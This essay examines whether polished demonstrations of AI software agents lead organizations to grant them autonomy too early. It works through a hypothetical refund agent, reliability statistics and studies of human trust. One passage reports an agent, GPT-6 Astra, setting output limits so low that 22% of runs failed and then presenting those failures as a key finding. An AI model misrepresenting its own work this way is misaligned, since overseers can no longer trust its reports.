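# Impressive Demonstrations and Premature Autonomy for Software Agents

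## Demonstrations, autonomy and the steps between them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when a developer connects it to the payment system and lets it pay refunds. Many organizations first see an agent in a demonstration, where a presenter shows an audience what the system can do on tasks and under conditions the presenter has chosen. Some of them soon let the agent act on live systems with little supervision. People disagree about whether the demonstration causes that step or whether commercial pressure and habit explain it better, and about whether organizations usually take it too early or too late.

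There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The one above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the agents that run on the company's Claude models. Software teams usually keep a test copy of a system, where a mistake does little harm, separate from the live, or production, system that customers are using. Production access is permission to act on the live systems and data that a business or its customers depend on.

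### Four separate grants

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval, given what it can reach and whether its actions can be undone. It differs from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's terms, treats capability as how well an agent does on benchmarks and autonomy as how far it acts without the user's involvement. A very capable model may still have to ask permission for every action, and a mediocre one may have unrestricted access to a database.

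It is less clear who sets an agent's level of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call it a "deliberate design decision" and describe five roles that it can leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging in each deployment from the model's behavior, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design. One can ask who made a design decision and on what evidence, but if autonomy also emerges from habit, an agent can end up with more of it than anyone decided to give.

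It helps to split autonomy into four grants:

- what the agent can read;
- what it can change;
- whether a person must approve an action before it happens;
- whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

Most published schemes separate some of these. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent on two attributes, impact and oversight. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from how independently the agent may carry it out. Its levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are observing, proposing actions, acting after approval, acting alone within set bounds, and delegating to other agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the point about undoing most clearly, saying that whether an action is reversible depends on the tool and on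 how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorized it.

A single score for autonomy would hide some risks. An agent that reads every customer's messages but changes nothing would score low, yet it may repeat anything it reads in its answers to someone else.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much autonomy agents had in early 2026. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls without access to the customers' wider systems. It tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

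### Demonstrations compared with other evidence

An organization deciding on these grants can use several kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A pilot is a limited trial on real or realistic work, run by the organization that may adopt the system. A service record is the log of what the system did in ordinary use.

| Evidence | Who chooses the tasks | How many runs the buyer sees | What happens on a failure |
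|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The presenter | One or a few | The presenter restarts, or moves on |
| Benchmark | The benchmark's designers | Often hundreds, reduced to a score | The score drops and nobody loses money |
| Pilot | The organization that may adopt the system | Dozens to thousands | Staff correct it; a few customers may notice |
| Service record | Customers, by turning up | Every run in the log | Customers or the business pay for it |

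The categories overlap. A pilot in which the vendor's engineers pick the cases is close to a demonstration. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, observe that tests now routinely serve as marketing too. A benchmark score on a sales slide is an obvious example.

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays, which helps explain what is peculiar about the top row. People who run an experiment do not know how it will turn out, while those who put on a display know, or very nearly know, because they have rehearsed it. His example was a train crash staged on 17 July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove a train into one of its fuel containers at 100 miles an hour on live television. The train weighed 239 tons, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, and the container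 lost 0.29 psi of the 100 psi inside it, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) records that the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

The board need not have cheated. The container did survive, and the crash was one of a series of tests in which engineers also dropped and crushed containers. But one container surviving one crash, under conditions its owner chose, supports a narrower claim than "the containers are safe". Collins and Pinch write in *The Golem at Large* that the conclusions people drew from such crash tests were "less clear than they appeared". Television viewers would have had difficulty noticing this. In *Theatres of Failure*, a thesis that reviews this literature, Perriam (2018)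 explains that Collins called the broadcast a "distanced demonstration" because viewers watched the crash as it happened but were not there.

Wally Smith interviewed experienced practitioners about commercial software demonstrations, and in 2009 he described what they do as a "theatre of use". In Perriam's summary, Smith compares the demonstrator to a vacuum-cleaner salesman at work on a householder's carpet. The salesman and the householder both understand that he is only showing how someone would clean it. The audience gets, in Smith's words, "a presentable copy of the messy private experiment".

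So the audience usually knows that it is watching a performance, which suggests that buyers are not simply fooled. But this doesn't tell them which parts are staged. Catelijne Coopmans, another researcher Perriam discusses, worked inside a medical-imaging software company and saw staff adjust demonstrations to hide the fact that some features did not exist yet or did not work well enough. A radiologist at the company's stand could know that this was a sales pitch and still have no way of telling which features were missing.

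Much of the staging is good practice. In his memo *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, Newell (1975), one of the founders of AI research, tells colleagues to show a frozen version of the program, test the whole demonstration on that version, try variations on the script beforehand and keep each story to a few minutes. A presenter who follows this advice avoids embarrassment but also steers the audience away from most of the places where the program breaks. Newell warned that a set-piece "probably conceals as much as it reveals", and wanted presenters to announce any fakery and hand out fact sheets with the qualifications that talk tends to skip. He also thought that most visitors did not know the field well enough to tell whether to be impressed. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), two designers at Sun's software division, were blunter about their own work in *Demo or Die*,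 describing the demonstration they built as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product".

### The usual path, with a refund agent

There are usually intermediate steps between a demonstration and unsupervised action. A hypothetical online retailer, for example, pays 200 refunds a day. A clerk needs about 90 seconds for each, so refunds take about five hours of work a day.

In a demonstration, a vendor's presenter types in a complaint about a broken kettle. The agent finds the order, checks it against the refund policy, refunds the customer and writes a decent apology. The customer and the order are fictional, and the retailer has not yet granted the agent any autonomy.

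**A trial on sample data.** The retailer copies 500 closed tickets into a test system and compares the agent's decisions with those its clerks made. The retailer learns something useful from this small pilot because it picked the cases itself. But closed tickets are tidier than live ones, because by the time a ticket closes, someone has usually found any missing order number.

**A connection to live data.** The agent now reads current orders and incoming messages and drafts refunds, which a clerk then pays. This adds risk even though the agent still cannot move money, because it can now read data on the whole customer base instead of 500 old tickets, and some of the messages come from people seeking refunds they are not owed.

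**Standing credentials.** A credential, such as a password or an access token, gives access to a system, and a standing credential stays valid until somebody revokes it. Copying drafts into the payment system is tedious, so the retailer gives the agent its own account there, and the clerk only has to click "approve". If the payment system has no setting to cap refunds, the account can issue a refund of any size. This step expands what the agent can change more than any other. It also involves the fourth grant, because money is hard to recover once it reaches a customer's card.

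**Removal of approval prompts.** An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse the agent's next action. After some weeks of clicking "approve" 200 times a day, the clerk asks whether the prompts are necessary. The manager switches them off for refunds under $50, and later for all refunds. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the clerk has gone from approver to observer, provided the clerk still checks what the agent does.

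Real organizations skip steps or take them in another order. Users also change the default settings of some products. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for manual approval by default, but its users switch to full automatic approval more often as they gain experience.

Dropping the prompts, the last step, doesn't change what the agent can access. The agent got that access earlier, with the live connection and the credentials, which many firms handle as IT tickets. People tend to argue about the last step because it looks like the moment of handing over. If the retailer held every refund for a day before paying it, a clerk could review the batch and cancel the odd ones, and dropping the prompts would be a much smaller step.

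The demonstration was evidence that the agent can handle a refund. All the later grants of autonomy depend on how often it will handle one wrongly, and a single good run provides little evidence of that.

### What makes a grant premature

A grant of autonomy is premature if it exceeds what the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not harm follows. People resist the last clause because it seems odd to call a decision wrong when it caused no harm.

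Suppose one retailer switches off the prompts a week after the demonstration and gets through the year without a serious loss. A second retailer keeps them for 90 days, counts how often clerks overrule the agent over those 18,000 refunds, and finds that they rarely do. It then removes the prompts only for refunds below $50. A month later, an update at the card company makes the agent pay some customers twice over a weekend. The second retailer's decision was still reasonable given what it knew, and the double payments were bad luck. The first retailer granted autonomy prematurely and avoided a serious loss by luck, though judging by results alone would make it look bold and the second careless. Its good year is therefore not a good reason for another manager to copy it.

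Hindsight also distorts judgments about granting autonomy. Investigators arrive after an accident, so they rarely see similar grants that ended well, and the warning signs look clearer to them than they were at the time. Collins and Pinch compare looking back at technology to a hall of mirrors in which "everything is seen as settled almost before it was thought about". A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was sound, but many outcomes, collected from both good and bad grants, do count as evidence.

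The definition doesn't specify how much evidence "supports" a given level of autonomy. There is no agreed number of error-free refunds that justifies removing a prompt, and the number must depend on what else the agent is permitted to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues more generally that an organization needs a stronger justification as control becomes less direct and actions become harder to reverse. A retailer that ran no trial has little evidence, so it can justify little autonomy. By the same test, an organization makes the opposite error when it keeps withholding autonomy that a long and good record would justify.

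Four views of the handover follow from this, and the first three can be true together. The first is that a polished demonstration makes buyers think an agent is more reliable than it is. The second is that competition and the hope of savings would lead organizations to hand over work whatever the demonstration had shown. The third is that people come to trust an agent more than they should after weeks of approving its work without incident. The fourth is that the usual problem is delay rather than haste, with organizations keeping people checking work that agents could already do alone.

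## The view that demonstrations mislead people about reliability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its failures are. It differs from the agent's average success rate. People who hold this view think that audiences infer reliability from one or two successes, and that managers then grant more autonomy than they would after watching a few hundred ordinary runs.

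Rabanser, Kapoor and four Princeton colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, make the most detailed case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), though they criticize benchmarks rather than sales demonstrations. Most agent benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run, which doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task tomorrow, or with the request worded differently. Their argument applies more strongly to a demonstration, because the presenter also picks the task. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan find that a short look at a very capable model can leave people overconfident about what else it can do.

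The view combines two claims. The first is that a few successful runs provide little information about failures, which arithmetic is enough to establish. The second is that people infer more from those runs than they support. This claim rests on experiments, and the evidence from them is more mixed.

### How little a good run proves

A demonstration can mislead buyers even when the video isn't staged and every claim is true. If the retailer's refund agent pays the right refund only half the time, at random, it is too unreliable to connect to the payment system. But if the presenter records the kettle refund five times the evening before and shows the best recording, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. An agent that is right 99% of the time would almost certainly produce a good recording too. A buyer who sees the recording therefore learns almost nothing about which of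 the two agents is for sale, even if they know it came from five tries. One unrehearsed live run would be better evidence, but still weak, because the good agent is only about twice as likely to succeed.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in five | Eight successes in a row | Fifty successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.4% | practically never |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% | 0.5% |
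| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Researchers write "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and "pass^k" for the chance that all of them do. A presenter with time to rehearse needs only a good pass@k, and all four agents in the table are similar by that measure. The retailer's customers depend on something closer to pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight customers in a row right only 43% of the time, and at 200 refunds a day it gets about 20 wrong.

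Long tasks have the same problem inside a single run. The kettle refund might take five steps: find the customer, find the order, read the policy, pay, and reply. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole refund succeeds about 95% of the time. If the retailer then asks the agent to reconcile a day's refunds against the bank statement, which takes fifty steps, all fifty succeed only about 61% of the time. The agent is just as reliable at each step, but a presenter who demonstrates only short tasks never has to show this lower success rate. For the fifty-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.98% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs an error, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that checks its own work.

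A buyer may also want to know how many clean runs would be enough. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n clean runs the upper bound on the failure rate p, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean refunds are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10%. If the agent had agreed with the clerks on all 500 closed tickets in the retailer's trial, the bound would be 0.6%, or slightly more than one bad refund a day. Lowering the bound to one bad refund a month would take about 18,000 clean refunds, or 90 days of work. The approximation is inaccurate for a single clean run, where the exact bound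 is 95%.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the cases to come, so it doesn't apply to cases a presenter has chosen. Five hundred kettle refunds without an error would be good evidence that the agent can refund kettles, but poor evidence that it can handle a customer who returns half an order bought with a gift card. The rule also doesn't cover a fault that affects every case at once, such as the card company's update that made the agent pay some customers twice.

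Picking the best of several demonstrations also leads buyers to expect too much. Suppose five vendors each run 20 of the retailer's tickets, and all five agents have a true success rate of 80%. Each should get about 16 right, but scores will vary by luck, and the best of the five will average about 18. The retailer buys the agent that scored 90%, then finds that it gets 80% right in service. Choosing the highest score tends to select for good luck as well as skill, and the luck does not carry over to the next batch. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the vendors differ in skill, the winner will probably be one of the better ones, but its next results will still tend to be worse than its winning score. The same thing happens when one vendor tries a dozen sets of instructions for its agent and demonstrates the one that did best on the demonstration's own cases. When results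 drop, the buyer may wrongly suspect the vendor of cheating or blame messy live data.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

These sums use the same success rate for every case. Real agents do better on some cases than on others, and how they vary matters a great deal to whoever supervises them. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure this variation by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted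 every task five times.

The team took its four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned each into something it could compute:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. The team reworded each instruction five ways, altered data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
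- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task the agent rated how sure it was.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules set for the task, and how much harm that does. A language model judged this from the logs.

The formula for outcome consistency, the part of consistency that concerns results, is short:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that fails all five runs also scores 1, because the formula measures repeatability and not skill.

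Consistency helps whoever manages an agent, even when the agent consistently fails at some tasks. Suppose two refund agents are each right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of refund types and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance of success on every refund and would score 0.04 over many runs. Over only five runs, chance raises the score somewhat, and even a coin flip averages 0.2. The retailer can use the consistent agent by sending the types it fails on to a clerk, but a clerk has to check everything the other agent does. Neither a demonstration of one refund nor an accuracy score can distinguish the two agents.

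Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of going about a task. Most models coped well with broken tools but many were sensitive to rewording, whereas one would expect roughly the reverse from a human clerk. People watching a demonstration won't see this sensitivity, because the presenter types the complaint in words that have already worked.

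Calibration, which is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations did low or moderate harm. The most common violation on τ-bench, for all models, was getting an amount of money wrong. The team left safety out of the overall score because it reasoned that an average would hide rare disasters, so the small overall gain does not include the drop in violations. Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse. A retailer using a well-calibrated agent with poor discrimination can know that one refund in ten will be wrong, but not which one.

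The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Each agent ran on a single scaffold, the surrounding code that gives a model its tools and instructions, and another scaffold might have produced a different profile. The language model that judged safety is not fully reliable, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. The experiments also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero where possible. Deployed agents often run at higher settings, so the results may overstate their consistency. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

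Even with those limits, the study is good evidence that one success is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". Their experiment had no audience, though, so it doesn't show whether people who watch an agent succeed are misled.

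### How people generalize from what they see

Vafa and colleagues asked people on a survey platform how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

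For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. That counts against a crude version of the view, in which one impressive answer makes an audience believe anything. When people did change their estimates, the changes were regular enough for a fairly small language model to learn to predict them. The researchers used these predictions to work out how various models would perform if people used each one only where they expected it to succeed. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes did serious harm, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

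It seems odd that a better model could do worse. The explanation lies in who picks the questions. A benchmark scores a model f on a fixed mix of questions:

Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

where p(x) is the share of question x in the mix, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In use, people choose the mix after seeing something of the model, so the score becomes

Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of question x among those that people give to this particular model. A better model raises t, but it can also change h for the worse.

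Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose, similarly, that a retailer makes 200 refunds a day, of which 150 are for whole orders, 40 are for part of an order and 10 involve a foreign currency. Agent A can handle only whole orders. Agent B can handle whole orders and foreign currencies but gets partial refunds wrong, so it is at least as good as A at everything. In its demonstration, A gets a refund in yen wrong, so the retailer gives it only whole orders, and it makes no mistakes. B handles the yen refund perfectly. The manager assumes that it can therefore refund half an order too and gives it all 200 refunds, and B gets 40 of them wrong each day.

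The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux offer an explanation of the manager's mistake in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). People assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI. They therefore conclude too much from an AI's success at a task humans find hard, or its failure at one humans find easy. The inference is usually sound for a human clerk, since almost anyone who can sort out a currency dispute can manage a partial refund.

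Other experiments suggest the same. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which options GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. That experiment concerned choices rather than mistakes, but it suggests that an audience fills in what a demonstration leaves out by imagining what a person would do.

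These habits are harmful mainly because AI performance is uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes tools that are highly competent in some areas and often wrong in neighboring ones. It shows that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use well if people cannot tell where it is likely to fail. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. An audience has to rely on such similarity when it generalizes from a demonstration.

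In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people decided whether to use an AI to draw diagrams. The researchers made the AI fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder diagrams. People used it less when they saw more errors. If they had assumed that diagrams hard for humans are also hard for AI, errors on easy diagrams should have put them off more than errors on hard ones. The researchers expected this but found no significant difference. This single experiment does not refute the theory, since it covered only diagrams and tested how people respond to failures, whereas demonstrations show successes, often on tasks that look hard. But it is a reason not to treat the projection of human difficulty onto AI as an established law.

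Watching an AI work can also lower trust in it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 experiments in which people became more averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. Rehearsed demonstrations may have the opposite effect because they contain hardly any errors, whereas even a good forecaster makes visible ones. If so, the 2015 result partly supports the view that demonstrations mislead, since it suggests that people who saw ordinary runs, including failures, would be slower to hand over the work.

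The participants in these studies judged answers, predicted choices or decided whether to use a tool for a small task. None of them was a manager deciding whether to give an agent the password to a payment system. The experiments make it plausible that a demonstration, at least a successful one, inflates people's beliefs about an agent. They provide much less evidence that those beliefs determine how much autonomy the agent gets.

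### The certainty trough

Engineers who build an agent have usually seen it fail, but their doubts often don't reach the person who signs the contract. MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist of technology, described this pattern in *The Certainty Trough*, decades before there were AI agents to sell. He asked how close knowledge of a technology affects confidence in it. His research on nuclear missile guidance systems, the subject of his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), suggested that the relationship is more complicated than confidence rising steadily with knowledge.

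The certainty trough is a pattern in which uncertainty about a technology dips at a middle distance from the technical work. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who design and test the system, because they know how much judgment went into the results. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but did not produce the knowledge behind it, such as program managers and users. It is highest among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a rival technology.

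At the retailer, the vendor's engineers would be on the left of the graph. They remember that the agent refunded the wrong kettle yesterday when a customer wrote "boiler". The retailer's head of customer service, who saw the demonstration and argued for the purchase, would be in the trough. A clerk who expects to lose their job, or somebody from a competing vendor, might be on the right. If the pattern holds here, whoever decides how much autonomy the agent gets is likely to be more confident in it than the people who know it best, even if nobody has lied.

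MacKenzie presents the curve as schematic, however, so it does not support numerical estimates. Incentives, as well as distance, can put the head of customer service in the trough, since a manager who has staked a budget and a reputation on the agent has reasons for confidence unrelated to the demonstration. The trough is therefore equally consistent with the view that demonstrations mislead people and the view that incentives drive the handover.

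### What one success can establish

Defenders of demonstrations reply that one genuine success proves a task is possible. They are right, and whether a task is possible is often what people want to know. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games from a single prompt. One run was enough to show that an AI could do this, and a second would have added little.

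Some work needs only one success in several tries. A programmer can test ten attempts and keep one that passes, and a designer can ask for ten logos and throw away nine. A recording of the presenter's best of five attempts then fairly represents what the customer will get, as long as the customer can easily recognize a good result and the failed attempts do no damage. Refunds meet neither condition, because checking each one takes the clerk's time that the retailer wanted to save, and a mistaken payment has already left the account. So a demonstration that is good evidence for a buyer who will check the output can be poor evidence for one who plans to stop checking.

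Viewers can also be impressed by a demonstration without giving the system autonomy. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told the same model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. But he had the model make a demonstration version instead of launching, and stopped before finding out whether it could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and not give them enough in return. Mollick is only one careful professor, so his case does not show how corporate buyers typically respond.

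### Whether capability brings reliability

A more serious objection is that the problem is temporary. A model that never makes a mistake is perfectly consistent, so if models keep getting better, reliability will improve along with capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true in the limit but call the point "practically vacuous" before then. They argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that researchers keep building harder benchmarks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

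The objection deserves more credit, because their own formula implies that an agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 75% accuracy the minimum is only 0.25, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent must also be fairly consistent. The formula is also symmetrical around 50%. An agent that improves from solving 10% of its tasks to solving half will often become less consistent, and will become more consistent only as it improves further. Some of the flat trend in consistency may come from models passing through this middle range of accuracy.

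How much this helps depends on how close agents are to the top of the range, which varies widely with the work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the one task it never passed accounts for three of its five failures. The sample is small, but the result looks more like the consistent refund agent than the erratic one, and a manager could plan around it. Agents are much further from the top in freelance work. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, with what a paid professional had delivered. The best agent's share of projects done at least as well as the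 professional had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, which still left more than four in five below that standard.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has run a test closer to the decision an employer faces. It gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper stresses that this score means the models failed the tasks, not that they automated two-thirds of them, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a human had submitted it.

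A demonstration would probably hide the kind of failure that occurred when GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up could have looked competent to someone who saw only the result.

By 17 November Epoch had tested newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A buyer who chose a model by its place on that index would still have needed someone to check its work. Hong and colleagues report that in the October round the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that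 calls for judgment. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while one of Epoch's designers produced a clean and simple one. Weak judgment also makes an agent a poor replacement for the human reviewer.

The test is a limited measure of reliability because it covers one organization's tasks and assesses the quality of the work rather than whether an agent would do it equally well five times in a row.

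Epoch dropped a basic chart-making exercise from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that the group now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Charts are easy to delegate at that level of reliability because someone at Epoch can look at a bad one and ask for another, whereas the retailer cannot simply redo a refund that has already gone to the wrong customer.

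## The view that money and competition drive the handover

A manager could know exactly how often a refund agent fails and still switch off its approval prompts too early. On this view, whoever decides on autonomy usually gains from it within months, while customers, shareholders or a later manager suffer when the agent fails. Fairer demonstrations would then make little difference, because the manager already knows how often the agent fails.

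Suppose the retailer pays its clerk $25 an hour, and issuing refunds without the clerk would save five hours a day, or about $45,000 a year. Suppose also that everyone involved knows the agent has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure, such as a weekend of double payments, that would cost the company $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the company should keep the clerk. But a manager who receives a tenth of the savings as a bonus would gain $4,500 a year by removing the clerk. If a failure would cost the manager $20,000 in pay and prospects, the manager's expected loss is only $2,000 a year. In nine years out of ten, the manager would also be able to report a saving and no incident.

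More generally, let S be the yearly saving, q the yearly chance of a serious failure and L the cost of that failure. The company gains from the handover if

S > q × L

and the manager gains if

b × S > c × q × L

where b is the share of the saving that reaches the manager and c is the share of the loss. When b and c are equal, the manager wants what the company wants. In the example b is 10% and c is 2%. The company should refuse any agent with more than a 4.5% yearly chance of serious failure, but the manager would accept one with a chance of up to 22.5%.

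Ordinary working life keeps c low, because managers change jobs before faults that develop slowly come to light, and those who stay can blame the vendor. Some losses never appear in the company's accounts, such as when a customer doesn't notice that a refund was $10 short.

Competition raises S. If a rival pays refunds in a minute and the retailer takes a day, the retailer's gain from a handover includes keeping customers it would otherwise lose. Even an owner who bears every loss might then accept a failure rate that seemed too high a year earlier, although the evidence about the agent has not changed.

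These figures are invented, and the argument holds only if b exceeds c in real organizations. There is more evidence about the incentives of companies that sell agents than about those of managers who buy them.

### Used cars and reliability

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. In a dollar version of his model, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so if everyone could see the quality, every car would have a price that both buyer and owner would accept.

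But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of $1,000, owners sell only if their car is worth less than that to them. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car is worth $375 to its owner and about $560 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and only 3p/4 to a buyer, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

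Reliability in an agent is similarly hard to see. Suppose one vendor spends $200,000 on testing and repairs that raise its refund agent's success rate from 90% to 99%, and another spends the same amount on features that look good in a demonstration. Both agents will probably refund the kettle correctly in a demonstration, so the first vendor can't charge more for its extra reliability. At best, its work improves buyers' opinion of refund agents in general, which also helps the second vendor. Akerlof makes the same point about any market in which buyers judge a product by the average for its group.

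The comparison is imperfect because a car owner who can't get a fair price keeps the car, whereas a software vendor can sell another copy at little cost and has no reason to withdraw. The argument therefore implies that vendors will spend too little on reliability, not that the market will vanish, and companies are in fact buying agents. It also holds only if vendors know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes ahead much as it would with full information. A vendor may know no more than the retailer about how its agent will handle the retailer's gift cards. In that case the remedy is a longer pilot, because the vendor has no hidden information to disclose.

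Akerlof also describes ways markets overcome the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and licensing certifies a minimum of skill. A vendor could also publish its failure rates.

### What vendors disclose

Few developers publish safety results for their agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 items they looked up for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and they found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a developer's account of tests and risks, that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying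 model.

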